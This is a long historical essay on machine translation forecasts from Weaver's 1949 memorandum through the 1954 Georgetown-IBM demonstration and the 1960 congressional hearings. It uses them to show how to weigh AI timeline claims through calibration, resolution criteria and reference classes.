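# What early machine translation forecasts teach about judging AI timeline claims

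## Machine translation from 1949 to 1966, and what it means to calibrate a forecast

Machine translation (MT) is the use of a computer program to translate text from one human language to another. Research on it began in the late 1940s, when electronic computers were only a few years old. In January 1954 Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had just demonstrated a machine translating Russian sentences into English, said that automatic translation in important fields might be three to five years away. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, reported that no useful machine translation was in sight. Useful machine translation did eventually arrive, decades later than Dostert had suggested.

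Writers still retell the story as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI), as in Stokel-Walker's *This book reveals how an AI winter, caused by poor machine translation* (2026), an extract from a history of AI. An "AI winter" is a period in which funding and interest collapse. The story is also a natural reply to AI timeline claims, which are statements about when AI will reach a named level of ability. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, was "probably a handful of years away". Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) set his forecast beside the complaint that the industry keeps promising breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". A critic who knows the history could add that people said in 1954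 that machine translation was a few years away.

The reply is historically correct, but we can't conclude from one bad forecast about translating Russian chemistry papers that a forecast about AGI, made seventy years later, will also fail. The early forecast still deserves some weight, because the people who made it were close to the work and had a running program. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker that studied the lessons of past AI forecasts, also found that some of the earliest published predictions supported the general impression of over-optimism in the field's first years.

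### Weaver's code-breaking idea

Warren Weaver (1947), a vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation, first described the idea in a letter to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Without any official knowledge, Weaver had guessed that wartime cryptographers had found methods that worked even on messages in an unknown language. He thought that perhaps a Russian article was therefore "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols", and that a computer could decode it.

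Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their connotations too wide, for machine translation to work. His example was Basic English, a simplified English with a vocabulary so small that a word like "get" has far more meanings than most words do. Weaver's reply addressed storage rather than meaning. He calculated that if every two-word combination of 2,000 words ("get up", "get over") were counted as a word of its own, the dictionary would still have only four million entries (2,000 × 2,000), which he did not think formidable for a modern computer.

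Two years later, Weaver (1949) launched the field with *Translation*, a twelve-page memorandum. In *The precursors and the pioneers*, a chapter of his history of MT, John Hutchins reports that the memorandum went to about 200 of Weaver's acquaintances and was probably the first any of them had heard of translating by computer.

The memorandum opens with a wartime story. A mathematician who knew Turkish wrote a message of about 100 words in that language, replaced the special Turkish letters with plain ones, and enciphered the result as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague who didn't know Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish, worked on it overnight and produced a string of letters. He thought he had failed, but after word breaks and minor corrections were added, the string was the original message. Weaver inferred that the method must have used letter frequencies and patterns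 that hold to some degree in every language, and therefore that all languages share statistical properties.

The story supports less than Weaver wanted it to. The colleague recovered a Turkish text that he could not read, and nobody in the story translated it into English. Hutchins (1999) says the fallacy was to confuse decipherment with translation, which is easy to do because the same person often does both in code-breaking. He adds that MT researchers recognised the mistake very soon.

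Weaver's memorandum contained other proposals. One was to use context. A reader who sees a page through a slit one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". If the slit is widened to show N words on either side, the ambiguity goes away once N is large enough, and the practical question is how small N can be. Another proposal drew on a 1943 theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which states that a machine of a certain design can deduce any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver argued that translation must therefore be formally solvable to the extent that written language is logical. He also pointed to Claude Shannon's new statistical theory of communication, which included cryptography as a special case. He thought the most promising approach was to look for what all languages share. He compared speakers of different languages to people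 shouting to each other from the tops of tall towers when they could walk down to a common basement and talk there.

Weaver hedged all this heavily and gave no date for any of it. He called his own ideas naïve and gave up on literary translation. He was more hopeful about technical writing, where he said the problem of multiple meanings is "enormously simpler". This belief shaped the choice of texts for years, and Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* highlights it. He wrote that "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, but that a process with a stated percentage of error, at a stated level of confidence, was almost surely attainable.

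### The 1952 conference and the growth of the field

For a while hardly anyone paid for the work. *Mechanical Translation* (Loomis, 1951), an internal Rockefeller Foundation memorandum to Weaver, listed only four people in the world who were actively working on it, two in California and two in England. One of the Californians had stopped the previous September for lack of money. Loomis had heard that the local groups were "starving and almost limited by the supply of paper and pencil". He suggested that the foundation might begin by bringing everyone together for a meeting.

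In June 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician whom MIT had hired the year before to survey the prospects for machine translation, convened eighteen people there: linguists, computer engineers, and a few others from organisations such as IBM, the RAND Corporation and the Department of Defense. They had few results to examine. Andrew Booth and Richard Richens, two Englishmen, had a dictionary program that looked up a word and, if it found nothing, dropped letters from the end until it reached a stem it knew. In their sample, the French for "it is not surprising to note" came out as "v not is not/step astonish v of establish", where "v" stood for a French word with no translation and the slash separated alternatives. Victor Oswald, a Germanist, had collected the technical nouns from German papers on brain surgery. After four papers, his list covered on average 80 per cent of the technical nouns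 in each new one. He reported translations that got the meaning more than 90 per cent right, but he assumed that the problems of syntax and context had already been solved.

Reifler's *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation* records a general impression that mechanisation was now "a distinct possibility" for some kinds of text. But some of the linguists had told Reifler privately that they could not understand the dictionary program's output. The engineers expected pilot machines within a few years, and said openly that these were meant to persuade foundations and other backers to pay for the rest of the work.

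Reynolds (1954), an IBM engineer, noticed in *The Conference on Mechanical Translation* that the computer engineers dwelt on the engineering difficulties, the linguists on the linguistic ones, and the psychologists and philosophers on their own. Each group agreed that adequate translation was near if the other two did their work. This is a bad way to reach a joint forecast, because each group ignores the chance that the others will fail. If each of the three had a 70 per cent chance of finishing its part on time, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three would finish on time would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

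The machine translation that most participants thought was near still involved people. Hutchins says in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that the participants already regarded good translation without human help as virtually impossible. Most expected that people would always have to prepare the text beforehand or correct the machine's output before use (post-editing).

Dostert arrived at MIT sceptical of machine translation but left convinced. A Department of Defense representative had said that the department would pay for a concrete proposal leading to a demonstration, and Dostert, an old friend of IBM's founder, began work on one. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, a computer at IBM's New York headquarters used 250 vocabulary entries and six rules to translate a set of chosen Russian sentences on 7 January 1954, and the next morning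 the story, including the forecast, was on front pages across the country.

Soviet researchers also read about it. In *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research*, Dostert (1957) recounts that in 1956 the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced its own English-to-Russian program and acknowledged the link to the New York experiment, which helped renew American interest. That June, Georgetown received a large grant from the National Science Foundation, and by autumn it had more than twenty researchers on the project.

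Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) is the best source on the scale of the growth. He estimated that in 1952 the world had the equivalent of about three full-time MT researchers, who spent not much more than $10,000 that year. By the end of 1958, he put the figures at 200 to 250 researchers and $3 million. Spending had grown about 300-fold in six years, doubling about every nine months, while the number of researchers doubled roughly once a year. These are one man's estimates, and the Soviet part is close to guesswork because Bar-Hillel had to rely on translated papers and a colleague's travel notes. Dostert later told Congress that the Soviet Union alone had between 700 and 1,000 specialists at work. Still, the field was clearly growing. The figures measure effort and don't show whether the translations were getting better.

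### Why governments paid

Most American funding for machine translation was public, and it was motivated by Russian science. Gordin's *The Dostoevsky machine in Georgetown* treats MT as partly a response to a perceived crisis over the expansion of Soviet research. American scientists and intelligence officers wanted to know what their rivals were publishing, but few of them read Russian.

*Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), from the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, records the figures used to argue for machine translation. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that about 780 million words of Russian scientific and technical writing became available each year, of which translators put some 53 million, or 7 per cent, into English. A human translator averaged at most 2,600 words a day, while a machine could print 3,000 to 50,000 words an hour. A study for IBM gave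 a smaller figure for what the intelligence agencies needed, 170 million words a year from Russian, with 26 million of them translated. Even that figure came from a company that was proposing to build the government a translation centre. The CIA, the National Science Foundation, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force were all sponsoring research.

Paul Borel, the CIA's witness, told the committee in *Machine Translation* (1960) that the agency had wanted a "usable product" from the start, even if it fell well short of a perfect translation, and would leave anything better to a longer programme. He also read out a 1956 letter from the agency's director, Allen Dulles, which passed on an assurance from leaders in electronics that unsolved technical problems need not delay a machine once the linguistic research was under way. This was the reasoning of the 1952 conference, now adopted by an official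 with a budget.

By 1964 the sponsors wanted an independent view of machine translation's prospects, so they had the National Science Foundation set up ALPAC. Its November 1966 report halted most American work in the field for over a decade.

### The terms for judging a forecast

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AGI, on some stated definition, will arrive by some stated year, and then learns for the first time what happened in machine translation in 1954. Should the estimate fall to 39 per cent, or to 10? A few forecasting terms make this question easier to answer.

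*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70 per cent to each of ten milestones in translation, about seven of them should arrive on time. A single miss is therefore weak evidence about anyone's calibration unless the forecaster claimed to be nearly certain. Dostert gave no probability, saying only that translation "may well be" accomplished by then. Weaver had come closer to a checkable forecast. He asked whether, in a text on sociology, seeing five words on either side of a word would give a 95 per cent chance of choosing its right meaning 98 per cent of the time. "Doubtless not", he wrote, but he thought researchers could find the number of words on either side, N, that met whatever standard they set.

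A *resolution criterion* is the test, fixed in advance, for whether a forecast came true. Bar-Hillel's criterion for what he called fully automatic high quality translation (FAHQT) was strict. The output had to be as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human editing. The CIA's criterion, a usable product, is much looser. Rough English that a chemist can puzzle out might pass the CIA's test but would certainly fail Bar-Hillel's, so two honest judges could read the same page and disagree about whether MT had been achieved.

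The *reference class* is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. Dostert's forecast belongs equally with other MT forecasts of the 1950s and with forecasts by people who have just staged a successful demonstration and hope for a grant. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If, hypothetically, twenty people in the 1950s had named a date for useful MT and two had been right, the base rate of success would be 10 per cent. A different class would give a different rate, and much of the argument over the 1954 reply is about which class a claim about AGI belongs to.

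Using this history to adjust a forecast takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to read the forecasters' exact words, because a paraphrase can turn a hedged guess about technical Russian into a promise about all translation. The second is to identify why the forecasts failed, since an old failure bears on a new claim only to the extent that the same causes still apply. ALPAC's findings and the role of funding need the same scrutiny as the forecasts. If funders withdrew in 1966, they caused some of the later delay, and that part is weaker evidence of how badly the researchers misjudged the technology. A fair score also covers the sceptics' predictions, including those of Wiener and Bar-Hillel, as well as Dostert's. The reader can then check which causes are present in AI today and compare the episode with other forecasts, both failed and successful, so that one vivid case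 does not stand in for all of them. The last step is to decide whether and how far to change the 40 per cent.

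## What the researchers predicted, in their own words

The best-known forecast in the history of machine translation comes from an IBM press release. Newspapers copied it so freely that the same few remarks by Dostert appear in many places and look better attested than they are, since all the copies come from a single source. *Electronic Translation* (1954), an unsigned notice in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, follows the release closely and gives the remarks at some length.

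Dostert told an audience of scientists, government officials and reporters that his team considered it "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. He stressed that nobody could yet "insert a Russian book at one end" and take an English book out at the other. "Five, perhaps three years hence", he said, "interlingual meaning conversion by electronic process in important functional areas of several languages" could be a reality.

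He put "five" first and added "three" as a more hopeful guess, so his main forecast fell due in January 1959 and the other in January 1957. His "may well be" suggests that he thought success more likely than not. The vaguest part is "important functional areas", because he never listed the areas. He did assume that translation would begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field, and that researchers would eventually learn from these how to handle everyday language, including terms like "charley horse" (a muscle cramp). He put no date on that second stage. His "several languages" went well beyond the demonstration, which translated only Russian.

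Dostert's forecast didn't mention quality, but his later writing suggests that rough output wouldn't have satisfied him. In a 1955 essay that Hutchins quotes, he aimed at "clear, complete statements in intelligible language", made from text that nobody had prepared beforehand and needing only the stylistic revision that human translations also get. A fair restatement of the forecast is therefore that by January 1959, and possibly two years sooner, computers would probably produce translations in some technical fields of several languages about as good as a competent translator's draft.

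Dostert's forecast was bold, but the common summary, that the 1954 team said translation would be "solved" in three to five years, is bolder. It omits his restriction to certain fields and his hedge, "may well be". Even Hutchins introduces Dostert's sentence by describing optimism about systems "capable of translating almost everything" within five years, which is more than Dostert said.

A year before the demonstration, two other researchers, at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), did come close to calling the problem solved. Oswald, whose brain-surgery word lists had featured at the 1952 conference, and Richard Lawson wrote that the major linguistic problems of "pragmatic mechanical translation" could "now be regarded as solved". In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) quoted the remark and answered that their facts did not completely support it.

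### Rules, a special machine and a print reader

Dostert also made a forecast about grammar, which is easier to check because it includes numbers. Nearly all the reporters had him saying that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. *Electronic Translation* says only that scientific and technical literature in general might take "as many as one hundred" rules, without giving a vocabulary size. Hutchins did not find the 20,000-word version in the press release and supposes that Dostert gave it in answer to questions. A reporter's slip is unlikely, since Jacob Ornstein's *Science* article *Mechanical Translation* (1955) repeated the figure as Dostert's estimate nearly two years later.

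On these numbers, the vocabulary would grow 80-fold from the demonstration's 250 entries, but the rules only about 17-fold from its six. Dostert was guessing that the system would need fewer rules per entry as it grew, with one for every 200 entries instead of one for about every 42. Hutchins says nobody knows how confident Dostert was in this guess.

Cuthbert Hurd, the head of applied science at IBM, made the other dated forecast from that day, which survives only in a reporter's paraphrase. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the *New York Times* story, in which Robert Plumb wrote that IBM "would now design" a machine specially for translation. The story said it should be ready in three to five years, when the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the language side of the system. Hurd's date thus depended on Dostert's, so if both men were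 wrong, their forecasts would not count as two independent failures. Hurd's forecast was also about hardware, and IBM could have built the machine on time without having a good translation program to run on it.

By October 1955 the plan had become less definite. Ornstein reported that IBM was "considering" such a machine and could not build one until the Georgetown linguists had worked out more instructions.

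Both men also needed a machine that could read print, because in 1954 an operator had to punch every Russian word onto a card. Dostert shared the common assumption that fast, accurate print readers would appear very soon. Bar-Hillel, the field's best-known sceptic, also assumed in 1953 that they would exist "soon", and in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) he saw a very good chance of one "in the near future". In 1959 he was still waiting. He estimated that typing Russian text accurately enough for a computer might cost half a cent a word, against perhaps a twentieth of a cent with a print reader, and he thought the difference could decide whether machine translation was economically worthwhile.

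### What the newspapers added

Some of the most extravagant predictions of January 1954 are not attributed to any named researcher. Harry Kenny of the *Christian Science Monitor* wrote, without quoting anyone, that IBM and Georgetown expected a number of "brains" to be "translating all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. Later in the same article he quoted Dostert, who referred more narrowly to "several languages" and "important functional areas".

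Earl Ubell of the *New York Herald Tribune* went further. He told readers that the machine would eventually translate a Russian sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework, and would use the context to determine which meanings of "taxi" and "apron" the writer intended. Hutchins found no evidence that Dostert or his colleague Paul Garvin said this. No other newspaper carried the example, and Hutchins concludes that it was probably Ubell's own. Ubell also gave no date for the prediction beyond "eventually".

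The researchers also contributed to the exaggeration. Plumb reported that Dostert and Garvin said they had chosen Russian because it was difficult, and that a system able to translate it "could handle anything". The press release also overstated how long the research had been going on. It described almost a decade of research by a handful of men, but Weaver had first raised the idea in 1947 and Dostert had begun work only after the 1952 conference. Anyone who believed the release would have mistaken the 250-word system, an early result, for the product of a long effort.

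The same release contained two cautions. One was Dostert's phrase "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", which the newspapers enjoyed, after the place where the Wright brothers made their first short flights. The other was that even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Hutchins says very few reporters mentioned this comparison. Ornstein did, but his article said "as many instructions" as the missile needed, not two and a half times as many.

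Later comments were more cautious. On 13 January, two days after Kenny's article, the *Monitor* ran an editorial pointing out that 250 words were far fewer than the several hundred thousand in a language. Its writer wondered whether the results might sometimes be stiff, but welcomed the work. Neil Macdonald, writing in *Computers and Automation* the next month, looked forward to scientists reading foreign papers as soon as they were printed, but said "a vast amount of work" remained. Ornstein thought the time "still distant" when anyone could put a Russian scientific book into a machine and get an acceptable translation out, and he doubted that any machine would ever manage fiction. Their caution was sensible, but it would be hard to score because none of the three named a year.

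### Georgetown's later claims

Dostert wrote a history of the field in 1957, about when the earlier of his predicted dates fell due, and did not repeat the dates in it. He now said that researchers were "barely past the threshold" of their investigation, and he admitted that some of the operations in the 1954 trial had been ad hoc. He planned next to translate a whole technical text by combining general rules with tailored ones, and to mark clearly which was which. One set of rules, for deciding when English needs "the", was right about 80 per cent of the time on the texts his team had tried.

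The boldest claim of the late 1950s came from Ariadne Lukjanow's group, one of four subgroups at Georgetown. Bar-Hillel visited almost all the American groups in the autumn of 1958. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959), he reported that Lukjanow's group claimed fully automatic, high-quality translation was attainable in the near future, which he took to mean "within five years or so". Her method sorted the Russian words in a set of chemistry texts into some 300 classes of meaning, and she held that this would give a single, adequate translation.

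Bar-Hillel did not believe it and said there were only two ways to test such a claim. Outsiders could choose a large and varied body of text and compare the machine's output with a qualified translator's, or the group could publish its whole program. Lukjanow's group had done neither. At a recent demonstration, the group had mostly translated material it had already analysed. On a text for which it had prepared only the dictionary, the output was far from high quality and occasionally ungrammatical, though readers could usually follow it. Bar-Hillel offered to produce a sentence from a chemistry text that the procedure would mistranslate or leave unresolved, and to do so within a week of seeing the procedure's details.

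This is an opponent's account. The five-year figure is his interpretation, and he knew of only one public document by Lukjanow, thirteen pages long, so her own wording of the forecast may not survive. Her later conduct also weakens her credibility. By September 1961 she had her own company, and at a conference that month in Teddington, England, her group showed excellent translations from *Pravda* but refused to try any other Russian text. Hutchins concludes that there was clearly deception, and adds that Georgetown had not sanctioned it.

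She also didn't speak for everyone at Georgetown. Michael Zarechnak's subgroup in the same project made smaller claims and planned to use a human post-editor for high-quality output.

### What Bar-Hillel expected

Bar-Hillel had doubts before the demonstration. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), he wrote that high-accuracy, fully automatic translation was "not achievable in the foreseeable future" because no available method let a machine choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. A machine would need either statistics on how often words occur together, which even linguists didn't have, or some way of learning, and machines that learned were still rudimentary. In 1953 he called the same goal "out of the question in the near future" and said it would require trillions of bits of storage, programs that learned, or some combination of the two.

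Still, the 1953 article ends with his own forecast that "within a decade, at most", researchers would have made "substantial achievements toward machine translation". He gave no test for "substantial", so almost any progress by 1963 would count. He also said a report by Kenneth Harper of UCLA showed "convincingly" that machine translation of scientific Russian was satisfactory and immediately feasible with a suitable dictionary. In 1959 he thought commercial translation by a machine and a post-editor was attainable in the near future, provided someone built a reliable print reader and a large team compiled the dictionaries.

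Dostert and Bar-Hillel therefore disagreed less about whether computers would soon be useful to translators than about how much of the work would be left for people. Bar-Hillel thought a good translation of a novel would require a machine as complex as a human being, and his longest forecast was that such a machine would "probably take millennia".

### The 1960 hearings

In May 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics asked its witnesses when an operational system would arrive. Most said the date was very hard to predict. The committee recorded that "the only optimistic estimate" was for some time in 1961, but did not say whose it was. The most likely source is the Air Force programme, which planned to demonstrate a print reader, an automatic printer and a dictionary of 550,000 words on a ten-inch glass disk working together by the autumn of 1961. Robert Samson, speaking for the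 programme, told the committee that readers could do the post-editing themselves and that smoothing the English was "somewhat of a luxury". If the estimate was his, it was for rough output, far short of fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT).

Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, was the first scientist to testify. In *Mechanical Translation Research*, Yngve (1960) said twice that he knew of no system, existing or proposed, that could give adequate translations in the next few years. He defined adequate as competitive with human translation, while few of the optimists had said what they meant by it. Pressed for a figure, he would have put the accuracy then possible below 50 per cent. But he distrusted such figures, because a system that was 95 per cent accurate might lose the 5 per cent that was new and important.

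Other witnesses were just as careful. Burton Adkinson of the National Science Foundation saw a "strong possibility" of complete automation one day, but said much more research was needed to learn whether it was possible at all. Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards thought that giving a machine everything a translator knows would cost too much "for many decades to come". Dostert compared his 1954 experiment to Lindbergh's solo Atlantic flight, which was still important even after jets carrying a hundred people had surpassed it. He offered the committee a test on a randomly chosen text, with a chemist judging the result.

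These researchers had a reason to sound hopeful, because federal agencies were spending about $2.1 million on the field that year and planned to spend $3.2 million the next. Most of them still declined to promise a date, which suggests that their caution was sincere, although a vague forecast also protects a long research programme from an awkward deadline.

Soviet researchers seem to have been even warier about dates. In 1955 Aleksej Ljapunov and Olga Kulagina ended an article on the American demonstration with a list of what was missing, including larger dictionaries, faster storage and print readers. Neither Hutchins's account nor the committee's contains a dated Soviet forecast. The claims Americans heard were about the present. Dostert told the committee there were indications that the Soviet system already worked for some languages, but the committee summarized Soviet work as largely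 theoretical, with very few computer experiments.

| Who and when | Claim | Falls due | Hedge or condition | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1951 | No high-accuracy, fully automatic translation | "Foreseeable future" | Allows rough or human-assisted output | Readers of a documentation journal |
| Bar-Hillel, 1953 | "Substantial achievements" towards MT | 1963 | No test for "substantial" | Computer engineers |
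| Dostert, January 1954 | MT in "important functional areas" of several languages | 1959, perhaps 1957 | "May well be" | Officials, scientists, press |
| Dostert, January 1954 | 100 rules for 20,000 words | No date | An estimate | Press |
| Hurd, January 1954 | A special translating machine | 1957 to 1959 | Georgetown finishes the language work | Press |
| Lukjanow's group, 1958 | FAHQT | About 1963 | Known through Bar-Hillel | Unknown |
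| Bar-Hillel, 1959 | Commercial translation by machine and post-editor | "Near future" | Needs a print reader and large dictionaries | US Office of Naval Research |
| Yngve, May 1960 | No translations competitive with people's | "Next few years" | "I know of no system" | House committee |
| Unnamed, 1960 | An operational system | 1961 | Others doubted the output's value | House committee |

### Whether the optimists were typical

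The mood among researchers was optimistic, at least at first. Bar-Hillel, who knew almost everyone in the field, wrote in 1959 that the early progress had given many researchers a strong feeling that a working system was "just around the corner". He called this an understandable illusion. The engineers of 1952 had been hopeful too, and the UCLA papers of 1953 were at least as confident as anything Dostert said.

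Dostert was unusual in giving a date, and in giving it to the newspapers. Many other researchers first learned of his project from the press. According to Hutchins, they thought the publicity was premature and objected to the demonstration of a plainly unfinished system. By early 1959 most groups had given up on fully automatic high-quality translation in the near future, and Bar-Hillel could point to only one subgroup that still claimed it.

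Nobody surveyed the field in these years, so its median forecast is unknown, and the surviving statements are not a fair sample. IBM preserved Dostert's forecast in its publicity, and later writers had a reason to repeat it once it had failed, while few people have had reason to quote Yngve. It is reasonable to treat Dostert as a somewhat overconfident member of a hopeful field in 1954, but his forecast is a poor guide to what experts believed in 1960, because most of those who testified would not name a year.

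## Why the forecasts failed

When Dostert gave his forecast in January 1954, his main evidence was a program that had just translated about sixty Russian sentences into readable English. The computer did work out each translation from a dictionary and a set of rules. But the program was poor evidence of how machine translation would progress over the next five years, as its handling of a few words shows.

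### How the program ordered and chose words

The 250 dictionary entries were whole Russian words, stems or endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. Hutchins, who reconstructed the system from its developers' accounts, explains that the first code determined which of the six rules the computer applied. The computer read the other two when applying a rule to a neighbouring word.

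IBM's press release illustrated word order with "gyeneral mayor", the Russian for "major general". In the dictionary, "gyeneral" had the code 21 and "mayor" had the code 110. The 110 made the computer check whether the previous word had a 21. It did, so the computer reversed the two English words and printed "major general".

The phrase "nauka o" shows how the program selected a meaning. "Nauka" means "science", and "o" can mean "about" or "of". The entry for "o" listed "about" first and "of" second, and its code, 141, made the computer check the previous word for a second code. A 241 selected the first meaning, and a 242 selected the second. "Nauka" carried 242, so the computer printed "science of".

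The developers attached the number 242 to "nauka" ("science") because they already knew that "of" was the right word to follow "nauka". The number itself had nothing to do with science or grammar. A person chose "of" while writing the dictionary, and the computer retrieved that choice.

This was riskier with the verb "yavlyayetsya", which has many English translations, including "is", "appears" and "represents". The dictionary offered only "appears" and "constitutes", and the computer again chose between them using the code on the preceding word. "Vladimir" carried 241, which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The word for "law" carried 242, which gave "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the word just before the verb was "compounds", although the subject was "science". The developers got the correct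 translation by putting a 242 on "compounds", which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery".

Russian speakers also use this verb to say that someone is the director. If the developers had added "director" to the dictionary and typed in the Russian for "Vladimir is the director", the computer, following the published rules, would have found the 241 on "Vladimir" and printed "Vladimir appears director". Changing his code to 242 would have made the computer mistranslate the sentence about his working hours. The clue to the right meaning comes after the verb, and this rule did not check there.

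### Sixty-five sentences with few patterns

Hutchins lists 65 sentences that the system translated or could have translated in 1954. A few are near-duplicates, and 51 use one of the same five verbs.

| Verb | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| prepare | 15 | "TNT is prepared out of coal" |
| determine | 13 | "The price of wheat is determined by the demand" |
| obtain | 11 | "They obtain iron out of ore" |
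| produce | 8 | "Starch is produced out of potatoes" |
| construct | 4 | "Houses are constructed out of brick" |
| all others | 14 | "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" |

Many of the sentences differed by only a noun or two. Alcohol, like starch, "is produced out of potatoes", and copper, like iron, comes "out of ore". None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so the developers stored "quality" and "the quality" as alternative translations of one word and arranged the codes to produce the right one. For each Russian case ending, the computer could print one fixed English preposition or nothing. Paul Garvin, the linguist who wrote the rules, chose whichever preposition "impressionistically seemed the most frequent".

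Garvin (1967), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, described the aim as testing feasibility with a "maximally simple but realistic" set of rules. The experiment succeeded by that standard. Before IBM programmed the rules, people who knew no Russian had tried them by hand on cards, which showed that the instructions were mechanical enough for a computer. Hutchins also accepts that the chemistry part could have grown a little, since with more nouns in the dictionary the program could have translated many more sentences about preparing one substance from another. He thinks the general sentences, which the newspapers preferred to quote, depended on entries and codes designed for the occasion.

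None of this showed how the program would do on text its developers had never seen. They had chosen the sentences themselves, and the dictionary contained only the words those sentences needed. A method that would fail on almost every page of new chemistry papers would have passed this test, just as a method that could handle them would. To distinguish the two, someone outside the project would have had to choose new sentences after the developers had finished the dictionary and the rules. Even so, Peter Sheridan, IBM's programmer on the project, who knew exactly how small the dictionary was, wrote in *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (1955) that "one language (Russian) was successfully translated into another (English)".

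Georgetown soon found that the method could not be extended far. A 1956 grant paid for a full team, which studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. By January 1957, the earlier of Dostert's two forecast dates, the project had in effect started again, with four groups trying four different methods.

### Why a hundred rules were not enough

Dostert's estimate of 100 rules for 20,000 words required each rule to cover 200 words, nearly five times as many as in the demonstration (about 42). This isn't absurd, because some grammar rules are very general. A rule for forming plurals, for example, applies to all regular nouns, however many there are.

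The rules of 1954 operated mostly on neighbouring words, and the number of possible neighbours grows much faster than the vocabulary. A dictionary of 250 entries allows 31,125 different pairs, while one of 20,000 allows almost 200 million, about 6,400 times as many. Most of those pairs never occur or cause no trouble, so the number of rules need not grow nearly that fast. Still, each new word can create exceptions for words already in the dictionary.

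The exceptions also interfere with one another. Each word's entry had room for only one code to select the meaning of a neighbouring word. That code could apply to the word before (221 or 222) or the word after (241 or 242), but not both. With a short list of chosen sentences, the developers could arrange that no word needed both. In ordinary text, a noun often stands between two ambiguous words, so the developers would have had to add another code or rule and check that the change did not break sentences that had worked before.

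A Soviet program from the same period gives an idea of the detail that real words require. By 1956 a Moscow group had an English-to-Russian prototype with 952 English words. It was better designed for growth than the Georgetown system because its developers kept the rules separate from the dictionary and recorded each word's part of speech. Its routine for "much" and "many" alone contained six tests, such as whether the previous word was "how", "as" or "very" and whether a noun came next. Georgetown had used six rules for its whole vocabulary. A test for one word is narrower than a general rule, but Dostert's 100 rules left little room for this kind of detail.

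Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake. Some years earlier he had devised a way for a computer to find the structure of a sentence. Each word was given one or more grammatical categories, and the computer then cancelled neighbouring categories, rather like fractions. The method worked on simple sentences, and he hoped it might work on all of them. By 1959 he was "quite convinced" that it would not. In "Paul thought that John slept soundly", he gave "thought" four categories, "that" three and "soundly" three, so the computer had 36 combinations to try. "Thought" needed more categories for phrases like "thought processes". He suspected that a thirty-word sentence might take trillions of operations.

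However, rules do not have to multiply without limit. Anthony Oettinger led the Harvard group, which was building a program to find the grammatical structure of English sentences. In *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation* (1963), he reported that the group's grammar had shrunk from 3,500 rules to 2,100 while becoming somewhat more powerful, and he hoped to get it down to about 1,000. He said that Bar-Hillel's fear of an unmanageable number of rules did not seem warranted in practice. But even 1,000 is ten times Dostert's figure, and the Harvard rules only analysed English sentences, without translating them.

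The rules in Harvard's program allowed too many readings of a sentence. Earlier programs had given each sentence at most one structure, with no guarantee that it was the right one. The Harvard program listed every structure its grammar permitted, which revealed far more ambiguity than anyone had anticipated. In one of Oettinger's examples, licences were to be refused to people who "apply for marriage licenses wearing shorts or pedal pushers". Pedal pushers are calf-length trousers, but the grammar also allowed a reading in which they were people, like dope pushers, who would be refused licences as well. His program found several further readings. He admitted that the example might look frivolous, but said that similar sentences occurred throughout the technical literature.

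### The box in the pen

A better grammar might remove some of those readings, but Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, described a kind of ambiguity that no grammar could remove. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it.

The argument runs as follows:

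1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Assume for simplicity that it has no other meanings.
2. Anyone who knows English well sees immediately that this pen is the enclosure.
3. Readers see it because they know how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. That information is not in the grammar of the sentence or in the rest of the story.
4. No existing or imaginable program gives a computer this knowledge. A programmer could add a special rule for this sentence, but the next example would defeat it.
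5. Sentences like this occur at least sometimes. A translation service without a human editor therefore cannot match a qualified translator.

Bar-Hillel's third step was aimed at Weaver, who had argued that a word's meaning becomes clear when enough of the words on either side are visible. Bar-Hillel agreed that this was true of an intelligent reader, but said Weaver and almost everyone after him had wrongly assumed it was also true of a computer. He added a second pair of examples, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that took "pen" to mean the writing tool because "inkstand" was nearby would get the first sentence right but the second wrong.

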